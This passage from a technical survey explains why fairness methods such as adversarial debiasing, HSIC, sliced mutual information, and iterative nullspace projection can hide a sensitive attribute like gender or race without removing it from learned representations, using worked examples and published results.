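where α and β run over basis functions of two large families. Each family comes from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two points are, and the kernels make it possible to calculate the sum without listing the functions. If the families are rich enough, HSIC is zero exactly when Z and A are independent.

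However, HSIC also falls under shrinking. Take z = c·A again, with the Gaussian kernel exp(−(z − z′)²/2s²), where s is the kernel's width. For A, use a kernel that is 1 for two people in the same group and 0 otherwise. Two values of z have a similarity of 1 if they come from the same group and of exp(−2c²/s²) if they don't, and HSIC works out as a quarter of the difference:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\tfrac14\left(1-e^{-2c^2/s^2}\right).$$

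With s fixed at 1, HSIC is 0.216 at c = 1 and 0.00005 at c = 0.01. It falls by a factor of more than 4,000 even though the information doesn't change. Setting s to the standard deviation of z cancels c and keeps HSIC at 0.216. That doesn't help if the revealing feature is a small one among many large ones, because the large ones determine s.

Mutual information itself is unaffected by scale, but with many features it is very hard to estimate. The number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of features. Sliced mutual information avoids this by projecting Z and A onto random directions θ and φ, measuring the information between the two resulting numbers, and averaging over directions:

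$$SI(Z;A)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\phi}\big[I(\theta^\top Z;\phi^\top A)\big].$$

Sliced mutual information is zero exactly when Z and A are independent. Rescaling all the features together doesn't change it, but shrinking only some of them does. Suppose Z consists of c·A and a second feature that is standard normal and independent of A. Almost every random direction mixes the two, so the second feature acts as noise. As c falls from 1 to 0.01, the sliced value falls from about 0.5 bits to about 0.01, while I(Z;A) stays at one bit.

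Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Slicing*, found more general problems. They consider two normally distributed vectors with d features each, where matching features have correlation ρ. The true mutual information grows in proportion to d, and without limit as ρ approaches 1, but the sliced mutual information falls towards zero as d grows. Even when one vector almost determines the other, the sliced value stays below 3/(d − 1) nats, or about 0.03 with 100 features, because two random directions rarely line up.

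Sliced mutual information also favours redundancy. Copying one feature over all the others destroys information but raises the sliced value. In one test, Semenenko and colleagues sent five strongly correlated features through a noisy channel. Removing the correlations first let 7.5 nats through, compared with 3.0 when they only standardised each feature, yet the sliced value was lower, at 0.17 compared with 1.82. When they trained an encoder on handwritten digits to maximise the sliced value, its features collapsed within ten passes through the data. In slides for a 2026 conference, they add that earlier experiments supporting the measure fail after minor modifications. Debiasing minimises dependence, so the collapse under maximisation isn't a direct objection to using the measure there. The more relevant problem is that with many features, a sliced value near zero is weak evidence that the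 information has been removed.

Searching for the most revealing direction works better for this purpose than averaging over all directions. In *Scalable Infomin Learning*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023) look for the highest correlation between a function of one projection of Z and a function of one projection of A. They restrict the functions to cubic polynomials of squashed projections, so they can calculate the best ones directly instead of training a network. For z = c·A, the correlation is 1 at every nonzero c, so the encoder gains nothing by shrinking z.

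*Max-Sliced Mutual Information* (2023) instead selects the k directions that together carry the most information. An invertible linear map can't change that maximum, only which directions reach it. In a test on US census tracts, the target was the share of children in poverty and the attribute was the share of women. The highest correlation found between a function of the features and the attribute was 0.795 without a constraint, 0.116 with Chen and colleagues' method and 0.026 with six selected directions. The correlation with the target stayed at about 0.95. The test follows Chen and colleagues' setup, in which neural networks search for these correlations, so the true values may be higher.

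### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to standardise Z before the adversary receives it. This loses no information, and in the example z = c·A it cancels c. Sadeghi and colleagues build a similar normalisation into their method and prove that an invertible map can put any representation in their class into the required form.

Standardising can't enlarge a small signal inside a large feature. An encoder could round a useful feature to two decimal places and then add 0.001 for everyone in group 1. The mean and standard deviation would barely change, but the third decimal place would reveal the group. Standardising also rules out a constant representation, because a constant has zero standard deviation. Sometimes a constant is the only function of the record that is independent of the attribute, which can happen when records have only two or three possible values. A standardised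 encoder then has to leak the attribute or output noise.

Another approach is to strengthen the adversary. Elazar and Goldberg enlarged its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, which helped with gender and age but not with race on the emoji task. Periodically resetting the adversary's weights didn't help further. Raising the penalty weight λ to 5 stopped the encoder from learning the emoji task at all. Training against five adversaries at once reduced the attacker's accuracy for race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten, the encoder couldn't learn the main task. In a version of the data where emoji and race were correlated, larger adversaries made the leak worse, raising the attacker's accuracy from 60.6% with the standard adversary to between 63.8% and 69.4%.

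*Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) is more optimistic. It gives a theoretical argument that, under certain conditions, adversarial training converges without leaking the attribute. Its experiments measure removal by minimum description length, which is roughly the number of bits needed to transmit the attribute labels to someone who has the features, including the bits needed to learn how to use them. This length was significantly greater than with ordinary training. But it can increase either because there is less information or because the information is harder to extract, as it is after shrinking.

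In *Unsupervised Robust Disentangling of Latent Characteristics for Image Synthesis*, Esser, Haux and Ommer (2019) train encoders to separate a person's pose from their appearance, so that a decoder can draw one person in another's pose. With an ordinary adversary, the pose features still contained information about appearance that the adversary could no longer detect but a separately trained classifier could. They therefore train a second classifier throughout, without passing its gradients to the encoder, to detect when the adversary has failed. When the second classifier detects more information about appearance than the adversary does, training increases a penalty on all information in the pose features.

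On a dataset of pedestrian photographs, they combined the pose from one picture with the appearance from another and tested how well a recognition model could identify the person in the result. The score was 6.6% with the adversary alone and 25.4% with the second classifier. The method still depends on the second classifier detecting what the first one misses. If both had weights capped at 5, both would measure almost no information at c = 0.01, and the penalty would stay off.

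A guarantee requires an upper bound on I(Z;A). The penalty of Esser and colleagues is one, since it measures how far the distribution of Z for each input is from a fixed normal distribution. That limits all the information in Z, and therefore the information about the attribute. But it penalises wanted and unwanted content equally, and at high weights it produces blurry images. Gupta and colleagues derive a more selective bound for encoders that compute Z from X and independent noise:

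$$I(Z;A)=I(Z;X)-I(Z;X\mid A).$$

They bound the first term from above with the same kind of penalty. They bound the second from below with a contrastive test, in which a scoring function must pick out each input's own representation from others in the same group. The encoder can then keep information about X as long as it isn't information about A. They also reward I(Z;Y|A) instead of I(Z;Y), since part of I(Z;Y) may be information about the group.

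Gupta and colleagues scored each method by how much of the achievable range of accuracies and parity gaps it covered, with 1 as the maximum. On census data their method scored 0.307, a method that combines an adversary with an upper bound came second at 0.251, and the best purely adversarial method scored 0.155. But in their final experiments they doubled the weight on the contrastive term because this worked better. The quantity they minimised was then no longer an upper bound on I(Z;A), because the extra reward for information about X can offset a real leak of information about A. Their theorem about acceptance rates still holds for the true mutual information, but a low value of this objective doesn't prove that the mutual information is small.

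## Deterministic networks audited for hidden attributes

Shrinking the features hides an attribute without removing it, because shrinking is invertible and so preserves information. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, apply the same reasoning to whole neural networks whose layers are all deterministic and one-to-one, meaning that no layer gives two different inputs the same output. Training such a network can hide the attribute but can't remove it. The paper also audits eight existing methods to measure how much information about the attribute remains in the features.

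### The theorem

A standard layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and applies an activation function σ to each of the resulting numbers:

$$Z=\sigma(WX+b).$$

Two common activation functions, tanh and the sigmoid, are strictly increasing and therefore one-to-one. Suppose the layer as a whole is one-to-one too. Each value of X then corresponds to a single value of Z with the same probability, so

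$$H(Z)=H(X)\qquad\text{and}\qquad H(Z,A)=H(X,A).$$

Subtracting H(A) from both sides of the second equation gives H(Z|A) = H(X|A), and therefore

$$I(Z;A)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid A)=H(X)-H(X\mid A)=I(X;A).$$

The same argument applies to each layer in turn, so even the last one carries as much information about A as the original record.

The theorem's statement also assumes that A is related to X only through Y. In the résumé example, this means that the résumés of equally qualified men and women have the same distribution. That is rarely true, but the proof doesn't use the assumption.

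### Layers with fewer outputs than inputs

Cerrato and colleagues say the result follows from the activation function being one-to-one, and holds even if a layer has fewer outputs than inputs. This is wrong for continuous data. Suppose the credit bureau records income and savings as continuous quantities. Income has the same distribution in both groups, but everyone in group 1 has above-average savings and everyone in group 0 has below-average savings. If the groups are the same size, the record carries one bit about the group. A layer with weights (1, 0) outputs tanh(income), which carries none. The tanh is one-to-one, but the multiplication before it isn't, because it gives the same number to everyone with the same income.

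In the scaling example, any single weighted sum of income and savings carries only about half as much information about the group as the two numbers together, so a narrowing layer loses information about A whatever its weights are.

The claim can still be justified if the data take finitely many values. Two different records x and x′ get the same weighted sum only if w·(x − x′) = 0, which confines the weights to a line if there are two inputs and to a hyperplane if there are more. There are finitely many such pairs, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of giving any two different records the same sum.

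For example, let income and savings be whole numbers of thousands between 0 and 99. The weights (1, 0) still lose savings. But with weights (1, 0.001), an applicant with an income of 42 and savings of 17 gets 42.017, from which anyone can read both numbers. The theorem draws on results from Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, which describes such networks as encoding information in arbitrarily fine variations of the features. The paper states the finite-data result only for almost all weights.

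A language model's input is of the required kind, since it is a sequence of words or word fragments from a finite vocabulary. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) studies the map from texts to a model's internal features and gives an algorithm that recovers the exact text from those features in linear time. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the remaining difficulty as computational, namely how to efficiently find the only text that fits the features.

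Restricting the theorem to finite data also makes it less meaningful for ordinary datasets. In a sample of 1,000 applicants whose records all differ, each record identifies one person and therefore that person's group, so within the sample I(X;A) equals H(A) even if the "record" is just a random number. A classifier can exploit this only by memorising the sample, which doesn't help with new applicants. The theorem is therefore informative when the whole population has finitely many possible records, as with a form made up of tick boxes, but not when the finite set is just the training data.

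### Ways around the theorem

A layer can remove information by giving different inputs the same output. The activation function ReLU does this by turning every negative number into 0. Setting a weight to exactly zero can also remove information, as in the example with savings. Rounding can have the same effect. In theory a sigmoid never reaches 1, but a computer using 32-bit numbers returns exactly 1 for any input above about 17, so 42.017 and 42.018 produce the same output. Developers can also round deliberately, by using features with few possible values or by assigning people to clusters.

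The theorem does not apply to a network with added noise, because the network is no longer deterministic. *FairNVT* (2026), a method for image classifiers, adds normally distributed noise to the part of the representation that carries the attribute. The paper acknowledges that full independence is hard to achieve.

None of these guarantees removal. A layer of 50 neurons that each output 0 or 1 has about 10¹⁵ possible outputs, enough to give everyone on Earth a different one. Removal can also reduce accuracy. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) proves, without assuming any particular architecture, that when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, a fair representation can't both remove sensitive information that ordinary training would have encoded and keep the information relevant to the task.

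### Why the true objective has no slope

Even a network that can merge inputs has trouble learning which ones to merge. Amjad and Geiger (2018) show in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* that for discrete data, the information in a deterministic network's features is piecewise constant, changing only when two inputs merge or separate.

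Take the city branch, where 50%, 30% and 20% of group 0 have low, middle and high savings, and the shares in group 1 are reversed. Code the bands as 1, 2 and 3, and let a ReLU neuron output x − t, or 0 if that is negative. As t increases, the neuron merges the low and middle bands and then all three:

| t | Bands that the output distinguishes | I(Z;A) in bits |
|---|---|---|
| below 2 | all three | 0.096 |
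| from 2 to just below 3 | high from the rest | 0.073 |
| 3 or more | none | 0 |

At t = 1.999, the outputs for low and middle savers differ by only 0.001, but I(Z;A) is the same as at t = 0. The gradient of I(Z;A) with respect to t is zero except at the two jumps, where it doesn't exist, so it can't guide gradient descent toward a larger t.

A real adversary provides a gradient only because it falls short of the ideal one. As with shrinking, the encoder can get nearly all the benefit by placing its outputs very close together, but those outputs still contain information about the attribute.

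Cerrato and colleagues attribute the flat objective to A being discrete, but the objective is flat only if X is discrete too. When the records X are continuous, I(Z;A) can fall smoothly to zero, as it does in the rotation example when the weights turn from income alone towards the sum of income and savings.

Amjad and Geiger consider several remedies. A hard cutoff on the output keeps the information finite but leaves the objective flat. Treating the output as a probability and drawing the decision at random makes the objective smooth, and adding noise to the features can also help. They suggest that penalising undesirable properties of the features directly may work better than repairing an objective based on mutual information.

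### Neurons that output random bits

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Representations with Stochastically Quantized Neural Networks*, use random draws to make the penalty smooth. Each neuron in one chosen layer computes a probability θ from the record and then outputs 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise. Let q be the average of θ over everyone and qₐ the average over group a. The information that neuron i carries about the group is

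$$I(Z_i;A)=h(q)-\sum_a P(a)\,h(q_a),\qquad h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

If a neuron outputs 1 for 20% of group 0 and 60% of group 1, and the groups are equally large, its output carries 0.125 bits of information about the group. No adversary has to estimate this information, and it changes smoothly with the weights because the neuron's average outputs do. Training minimises the sum of the task loss, weighted by 1 − γ, and the information summed over all neurons, weighted by γ.

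The paper claims to prove that this total is never less than I(Z;A) for the whole layer, which would make the total the upper bound that adversarial training lacks. The proof is wrong because it assumes that a quantity called informativeness can't be negative. Two neurons can match for men and differ for women, like the two features in the linear guardedness example. The penalty is then zero, although the two neurons together reveal sex completely. The network can produce this pattern if the record determines both neurons' probabilities, because their draws are independent only for a given record.

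This version of the method is called BinaryBernoulli. A second version, BinaryMI, avoids the problem by counting how often each pattern of the whole layer occurs in each group. However, m neurons can form 2ᵐ patterns, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the layer's width. The best settings had 10 neurons per hidden layer for COMPAS, the criminal defendant dataset, but 50 for census data, where training used batches of 228 people. If the counts come from one batch and most neurons vary, nearly every pattern occurs only once. The estimate is then close to H(A) whatever the network has learned, as it is for any sample of distinct records. A narrower layer would make counting easier but limit what the network can compute. Averaging over repeated random draws might also help, but the paper did not test this.

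BinaryMI had the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness on COMPAS and the census data, and BinaryBernoulli came close. The comparison included an adversarial classifier and a variational autoencoder (a network that encodes each input with random noise). A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was then trained to recover the attribute from the features. BinaryBernoulli hid the attribute well on the census data and on data from a bank's marketing campaign, but comparatively poorly on COMPAS. The gap in the proof would allow such a leak, but nobody has shown that it caused this one.

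The penalty weight γ was also easier to use with BinaryBernoulli than with the adversarial classifier. On COMPAS, γ had a correlation of 0.92 with BinaryBernoulli's fairness score and −0.84 with its accuracy (measured by AUC). γ had little consistent effect on the adversarial classifier.

Another experiment used handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. Each digit was assigned a colour, which appeared in 99% of its training images, while the colours in the test images were random. BinaryBernoulli identified 96.0% of the test digits correctly, compared with 89.1% for an ordinary network and 93.6% for RUBi, the best earlier method in the comparison. When 99.5% of the training images had the assigned colour, the scores were 90.6%, 72.1% and 90.4%. BinaryMI scored 88.5% with the 99% training set, slightly below the ordinary network, and 89.1% with the 99.5% set.

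This success can't have come from features that were independent of colour on the training images. If the exceptions are evenly spread, knowing the colour reduces the uncertainty about the digit from 3.32 bits to about 0.11. If the network classifies training images at least as accurately as test images, its features identify at least 96% of the training digits and so carry at least 2.9 bits about them. By the inequality I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;A) + H(Y|A), they also carry at least 2.8 bits about the training colours. The network relied less on the background, but features that reveal the digit also reveal the colour that usually goes with it.

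### The audit

The 2024 audit used software called EvalFRL to test both kinds of network on six datasets. The attribute was ethnicity in COMPAS, sex in the Adult census data and German credit records, age in the bank marketing data, and race in two census datasets, one each from Alaska and Hawaii. Cerrato and colleagues chose those two states because linear models predicted race from the records much worse than more flexible models did, which suggested that removing information about race would be hard.

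For each method and dataset, they split the people into training and test sets in 15 ways. For each split, they tried 100 combinations of settings, fitting each three times, and kept the combination that predicted Y best. They then retrained the network with 11 values of γ from 0 to 1 and took the features from its second-to-last layer. Finally, they used an automated search over classifiers to recover A from the training features and tested the result on the held-out people.

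This comes to about 225,000 model fits, which matches the total they report. They also report 110,000 fits by the automated search. The design implies 7,920 separate searches, so each probably tried about 14 classifiers.

| Method | How it tries to remove A | Features | Recovery of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| BinaryMI | penalises information found by counting | random bits | near chance at high γ |
| DetBinaryMI | same penalty, without random draws | deterministic, rounded | near chance at high γ |
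| VFAE | adds noise and matches the groups' distributions | random | near chance at high γ |
| ICVAE | penalises an upper bound on information | random | near chance at high γ |
| DebiasClassifier | adversary with gradient reversal | deterministic | above chance at many or all γ |
| NVP | moves A into one feature, then sets it to zero | deterministic | above chance at many or all γ |
| Deep Domain Confusion | matches the groups' distributions | deterministic | above chance at many or all γ |
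| LFR | compares people with prototypes | deterministic as tested | above chance at many or all γ |

The paper plots each dataset's recovery and task scores instead of listing them, but it reports the same split between the two sets of methods. Zemel and colleagues' original LFR was random, but the audited implementation returned the same continuous features every time for a given input, so it counts as deterministic here.

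Most methods had similar trade-offs between accuracy and fair decisions on the Adult, bank marketing and German credit data, though deterministic methods were generally somewhat more accurate. On COMPAS the adversarial method did best. Its decisions were mostly fair at higher values of γ, but its features still revealed ethnicity. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that when A and Y are correlated, a weak final classifier can make roughly equal decisions because it uses little of what the features contain. A data owner who checked only those decisions might then pass on features that allow someone else to discriminate.

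### How far the audit supports the theorem

Cerrato and colleagues say that the results confirm the theorem. They predicted the split, but the theorem doesn't explain all of it. When they repeated the adversarial tests with ReLU, which the theorem doesn't cover, recovery of A still stayed about the same as γ increased. The theorem doesn't cover NVP either, because setting a feature to zero merges inputs. NVP leaked because its other features still contained information about A.

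The theorem also doesn't determine how accurately a classifier will recover A. A deterministic network could keep all the information about the attribute but encode it so finely that the automated search found nothing. The audited methods therefore leaked more than the theorem requires, since they failed even to hide the attribute from the search. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), logistic regression, a much simpler test than the automated search, still recovered considerable information about the attributes after adversarial training. The paper's possible explanations are that the adversary was too limited and that the attributes were correlated with the target.

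The most informative comparison is between BinaryMI and DetBinaryMI, which differ mainly in whether the bits are random. Both brought recovery of the hidden attribute close to chance, so rounding can be enough without noise. The other methods differ in both their penalties and their features, so the audit can't show which made the difference.

Two features of the design make the comparison harder to interpret. The search for good settings used γ = 0, where the fairness penalty has no effect, so it couldn't tune settings that matter only for removal. At γ = 1 the task loss has no weight, so a network can reduce recovery to chance by outputting a constant. Low recovery at high γ therefore shows useful removal only if the same features still predict Y well.

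## Removing gender from a profession classifier: how repeated projection can erase everything

A representation can lose all its useful information even when the data would allow an encoder to remove the attribute and keep that information. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows how this happens with a representation of two features, one for profession and one for gender. The paper examines adversarial training and iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method from *Null It Out* that removes an attribute from a network's features after training.

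INLP begins by training a linear classifier to predict gender from the features. If w is the classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1, INLP then subtracts the part of each representation that lies along w:

$$z' = z-(w\cdot z)\,w.$$

The classifier now gives everyone the same score. Another linear classifier may still predict gender from the projected features, so INLP trains one, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than guessing the more common gender. Each round removes one dimension. *Null It Out* used 35 rounds on word vectors and 300 on features from BERT, a language model.

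*Null It Out* argues that this projection is the least harmful way to remove what the classifier uses, because it moves the points as little as possible. But that doesn't help if the classifier uses the wrong direction.

### Why the gender classifier uses profession

Suppose there are equal numbers of male engineers, female engineers, male nurses and female nurses. The profession feature is 1 for engineers and −1 for nurses. The gender feature is 1 for male engineers, 2.5 for male nurses, −1 for female nurses and −2.5 for female engineers, so its sign alone predicts gender with 100% accuracy.

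A max-margin classifier uses the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. A classifier that uses only the gender feature has a margin of 1. The people nearest the boundary are male engineers and female nurses, and among them, profession also predicts gender.

Turning the weight vector 10 degrees towards the profession feature increases the male engineers' distance from the boundary from 1 to cos 10° + sin 10°, or about 1.16. The male nurses' distance falls from 2.5 to about 2.29, but they are still farther from the boundary than the engineers. The same happens among the women, so the margin rises from 1 to 1.16. Turning further increases the margin until everyone is equally far from the boundary, at about 37 degrees. The weights are then 0.6 on profession and 0.8 on gender, and the margin is 1.4.

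Kumar and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a linear rule on the task features can separate the two genders among the examples nearest to the gender-only classifier's boundary. If there is only one gender feature, this condition is also necessary. If some male nurses had also been at a distance of 1, turning the weights would have brought them closer to the boundary, and the best classifier would have ignored profession.

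Profession and gender needn't be correlated overall. In the example, half of the men and half of the women are engineers, so the correlation is zero. The proof is for max-margin classifiers, but logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if trained for long enough.

### From mixed features to the zero vector

With weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the first projection replaces the profession feature with 0.64 times itself minus 0.48 times the gender feature:

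| Person | Original (profession, gender) | After one projection | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male engineer | (1, 1) | (0.16, −0.12) | (0, 0) |
| Female engineer | (1, −2.5) | (1.84, −1.38) | (0, 0) |
| Male nurse | (−1, 2.5) | (−1.84, 1.38) | (0, 0) |
| Female nurse | (−1, −1) | (−0.16, 0.12) | (0, 0) |

Before the projection, a profession classifier that uses only the first feature gave male and female engineers the same score. Now it scores them 0.16 and 1.84, respectively. A male engineer with a gender feature of 2.5 would move to (−0.56, 0.42) and be classified as a nurse. Adding him to the data wouldn't have changed the gender classifier, since he is far from its boundary.

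Gender still isn't linearly guarded, because a rule that guesses "man" when the new profession feature is below −1 and "woman" otherwise is right 75% of the time. Everyone's representation now lies on a single line, so a second projection sends them all to zero. No later step can undo the first projection, because it isn't invertible.

Kumar and colleagues prove that each round shortens every representation that has a component along the newly found direction. Enough such rounds can shrink a representation to the zero vector.

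Projecting out only the gender feature would have left 1 for engineers and −1 for nurses, which is independent of gender and predicts profession perfectly. Unlike in the lending example, where unequal repayment rates limited every encoder, the base rates here are equal and the whole loss comes from the method.

### The same problem in adversarial training

In Kumar and colleagues' adversarial training setup, an encoder combines the two features into one number. From that number, a linear classifier predicts profession and a linear adversary predicts gender. The problem now comes from the examples nearest the profession boundary.

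Suppose each person is represented by a profession feature and a gender feature, in that order, with male engineers at (1, 1), female engineers at (2.5, −1), female nurses at (−1, −1) and male nurses at (−2.5, 1). An encoder that outputs only the profession feature gives a margin of 1. One that outputs 0.8 times profession plus 0.6 times gender gives a margin of 1.4. Both outputs are positive for engineers and negative for nurses, so an adversary that guesses gender from the sign is right half the time with either encoder. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show which encoder uses gender, and training for a large profession margin selects the one that does.

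The same holds for the full adversarial objective under further conditions, including a limit on the adversary's weight. A small shift towards using gender then improves the objective, so training would move away from the clean encoder even if it started there.

A clean feature, in the causal sense used here, doesn't change when only the person's gender changes. This is different from independence, and the two conflict in this example. The encoder that uses gender outputs 1.4 for every engineer and −1.4 for every nurse, so its output is independent of gender. The clean encoder outputs 1 for male engineers and 2.5 for female engineers, which reveals their gender. Zhang and colleagues' artificial example was similar because the model needed a negative weight on the protected attribute to make its predictions independent of it. With other numbers, both encoders may reveal gender. If the female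 engineers were at (4, −1) and the male nurses at (−4, 1), the encoder with the largest margin would output 1.41 for male engineers and 2.12 for female engineers.

### Tests on synthetic sentences, MultiNLI and tweets

Kumar and colleagues tested both methods on four datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Attribute to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | does the sentence contain number words? | sentence length |
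| MultiNLI | does the second sentence contradict the first? | negation words such as "never" |
| Twitter-PAN16 | does the tweet mention another user? | author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | is the tweet's sentiment positive? | author's race, inferred from dialect and location |

They varied κ, the share of examples in which the task label and the attribute agree. At κ = 0.5 the two are unrelated, and at κ = 1 they always agree.

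The INLP experiment began with a classifier that didn't use the attribute, because all its training examples had the same value of it, such as sentence pairs without negation words. The classifier was then frozen and put through about 20 rounds of projection. A good removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged.

On the synthetic text, accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every level of κ, and it fell faster when κ was higher. For the real datasets, the results can be compared with the highest accuracy that full independence would allow. If both labels are evenly split, the base rates differ by 2κ − 1, so the limit is 1.5 − κ:

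| κ | Limit under independence | MultiNLI after INLP | Both Twitter datasets after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | above chance | no comparable collapse |
| 0.6 | 90% | about 50% | below 60% |
| 0.7 | 80% | about 50% | below 60% |
| 0.8 | 70% | about 50% | below 60% |
| 0.9 | 60% | about 50% | below 60% |
| 0.99 | 51% | about 50% | below 60% |

At κ = 0.99, accuracy falls to about 50%, which is close to what independence would require anyway. The results at κ = 0.6 and 0.7 are better evidence against the method, because an otherwise perfect classifier could have satisfied independence with far higher accuracy.

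The real datasets don't quite test the theorem, which assumes the representation contains a good feature for the attribute. At κ = 0.5, the attribute classifier was right only about half the time, which suggests the clean network's features held little direct information about the attribute. At higher values of κ, the attribute classifier could still beat chance by using the task features, which INLP then removed.

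The representations became shorter with each round but didn't reach zero. Kumar and colleagues suggest this is because the representations also contained features unrelated to the attribute, which INLP doesn't target. The task classifier could still collapse, since a linear classifier for a yes-or-no task depends on only one direction, which INLP could remove.

These results also undermine amnesic probing, a technique for testing whether a model uses a concept. Researchers remove the concept with INLP and take a fall in task accuracy as evidence that the model was using it. Here accuracy fell even though the classifiers hadn't used the concept.

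### The spuriousness score

In real text, researchers usually can't change an author's gender and see whether the prediction changes. Kumar and colleagues therefore look at the minority group, meaning the examples that go against the correlation. If most engineers in the data are men and most nurses are women, the minority group is the female engineers and male nurses. A classifier that relies on gender should do badly on them. The spuriousness score of a classifier f compares its accuracy on this group with that of a clean classifier:

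$$\psi(f)=\left|1-\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_f(S_{\min})}{\mathrm{Acc}^*(S_{\min})}\right|.$$

If the clean classifier is right about 80% of the minority group and f is right about 60%, the score is 0.25. On the synthetic text, where the researchers could change a sentence's length directly, the correlation between the score and the resulting change in the prediction was 0.83 when 10% of the labels were wrong and 0.95 when 30% were.

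However, the score doesn't show why accuracy fell. A collapsed classifier that guesses at random would classify 50% of the minority group correctly and score 0.375, although it uses no information from the features. The score also measures what one classifier uses rather than what the features contain, so it wouldn't reassure a data owner who planned to share the features.

Adversarial training lowered the score on MultiNLI but left it well above zero. It made no significant difference on the Twitter datasets. On synthetic text with noisy labels, the score was zero after ordinary training and positive after adversarial training. When Kumar and colleagues started adversarial training from a clean classifier, the score rose on both the synthetic text and MultiNLI. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced the reliance on sentence length.

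On MultiNLI the adversary's accuracy stopped falling at about κ instead of reaching 50%. Even a representation without the attribute's own features would allow an accuracy of κ, because the task label alone is enough to predict the attribute that often. But an accuracy of κ doesn't prove that those features are gone.

### Stopping early and other repairs

One answer is to stop projecting when task accuracy begins to fall. On the synthetic text with κ = 0.8, that point came after about seven rounds. Stopping there preserved accuracy but kept the mixed features, so changing a sentence's length changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, although the original classifier had ignored length.

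Another answer is to retrain the final layer, as *Null It Out* recommends. When Kumar and colleagues retrained it after every round, the collapse was less severe, but accuracy still fell by more than 20% at κ above 0.8 on the three datasets they report. Stopping early still left the synthetic classifier more dependent on length than it was at the start.

*Null It Out* also has a refinement that deals directly with the correlation. In each round, it trains the gender classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession. In the engineer and nurse example this works perfectly, because all engineers have the same profession feature and only the gender feature can separate them. The paper used this refinement on tweets, with race as the attribute and sentiment as the task, and retrained the final layer:

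| Share of positive tweets by Black authors | Accuracy before and after INLP | Gap in true positive rates before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% → 75% | 0.19 → 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% → 74% | 0.29 → 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% → 66% | 0.38 → 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% → 67% | 0.45 → 0.15 |

So the refinement didn't prevent a large loss when the correlation was strong. But repeated projection doesn't always destroy the features. After 35 rounds on word vectors, the similarities between the vectors matched human judgements better, and the correlation on one test rose from 0.373 to 0.489.

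A single, better-chosen projection may avoid the problem. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removes only the direction between the two groups' averages. In its tests, one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the remaining word vectors less, although INLP did better on a test of stereotyped associations. In the engineer and nurse example, men and women have the same average profession feature, so this method removes exactly the gender feature. *LEACE*, which also has a closed-form solution, keeps the profession feature too.

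*Shielded Representations* (2023) instead uses the gradients of a neural network classifier to move each representation to a point where that classifier can't predict the attribute. Unlike INLP, it doesn't remove a dimension in every round. But it still relies on a classifier to locate the attribute, and Kumar and colleagues conjecture that every method that does so has similar failures.

### Protecting the task direction

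Averages are less helpful when profession and gender are correlated. Suppose 80% of the men and 20% of the women are engineers, and the features keep their original values. The groups' averages now differ in profession as well as gender, so removing the direction between them also affects the information about profession.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a requirement to protect the task. Their method, which they call SPLICE and later work calls SPLINCE, looks for a projection P that satisfies

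$$P\,\mathrm{Cov}(Z,A)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad P\,\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Y)=\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Y).$$

The first condition gives linear guardedness, and the second keeps the covariance between the features and the task label unchanged. Among the projections that meet both, SPLINCE uses the one that changes the representations least. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) notes that preserving only the size of the task covariance would generally be a weaker requirement, because the covariance could still change direction.

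In the correlated example, SPLINCE and LEACE both keep only one number for each person, 1.3 times profession minus 0.6 times gender. They differ in how they turn it back into two features. The average profession feature among engineers, originally 1, is 0.64 after LEACE and still 1 after SPLINCE. The number predicts profession perfectly, which would be impossible at these base rates if it were fully independent of gender. But it is only linearly guarded and still depends on gender, equalling 0.7 for male engineers and 2.8 for female ones.

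Both methods keep the same number of directions, so a newly trained linear classifier can do equally well with either. Holstege and colleagues prove this for any two projections that remove the same directions, as long as retraining doesn't penalize large weights. SPLINCE can therefore help only when the final layer stays frozen or retraining penalizes large weights.

They tested the second case on biographies, where the task was to identify professors and the attribute was gender, and on toxic comments in three languages, where the attribute was language. The test data had no correlation between task and attribute. As the correlation in the training data grew, SPLINCE became more accurate than LEACE, both overall and for the group with the lowest accuracy.

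For the frozen case, they used Llama language models and prompts about professions, such as "the plumber wanted that". They measured how strongly the odds of "he" over "she" depended on stereotypes and on factual gender, as in "waiter" and "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit increase in the stereotype score multiplied the odds by 3.6 originally and by about 0.8 after either LEACE or SPLINCE. The multiplier for factual gender was 15.7 originally, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLINCE. Preserving the covariance thus protected the factual information but still changed the model's behaviour.

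Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLINCE can distort the representations and sometimes fails in a network's middle layers, and that they have no theory of when it should outperform LEACE. SPLINCE also requires the task and attribute covariances to point in different directions.

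## Erasing gender and race from language model representations

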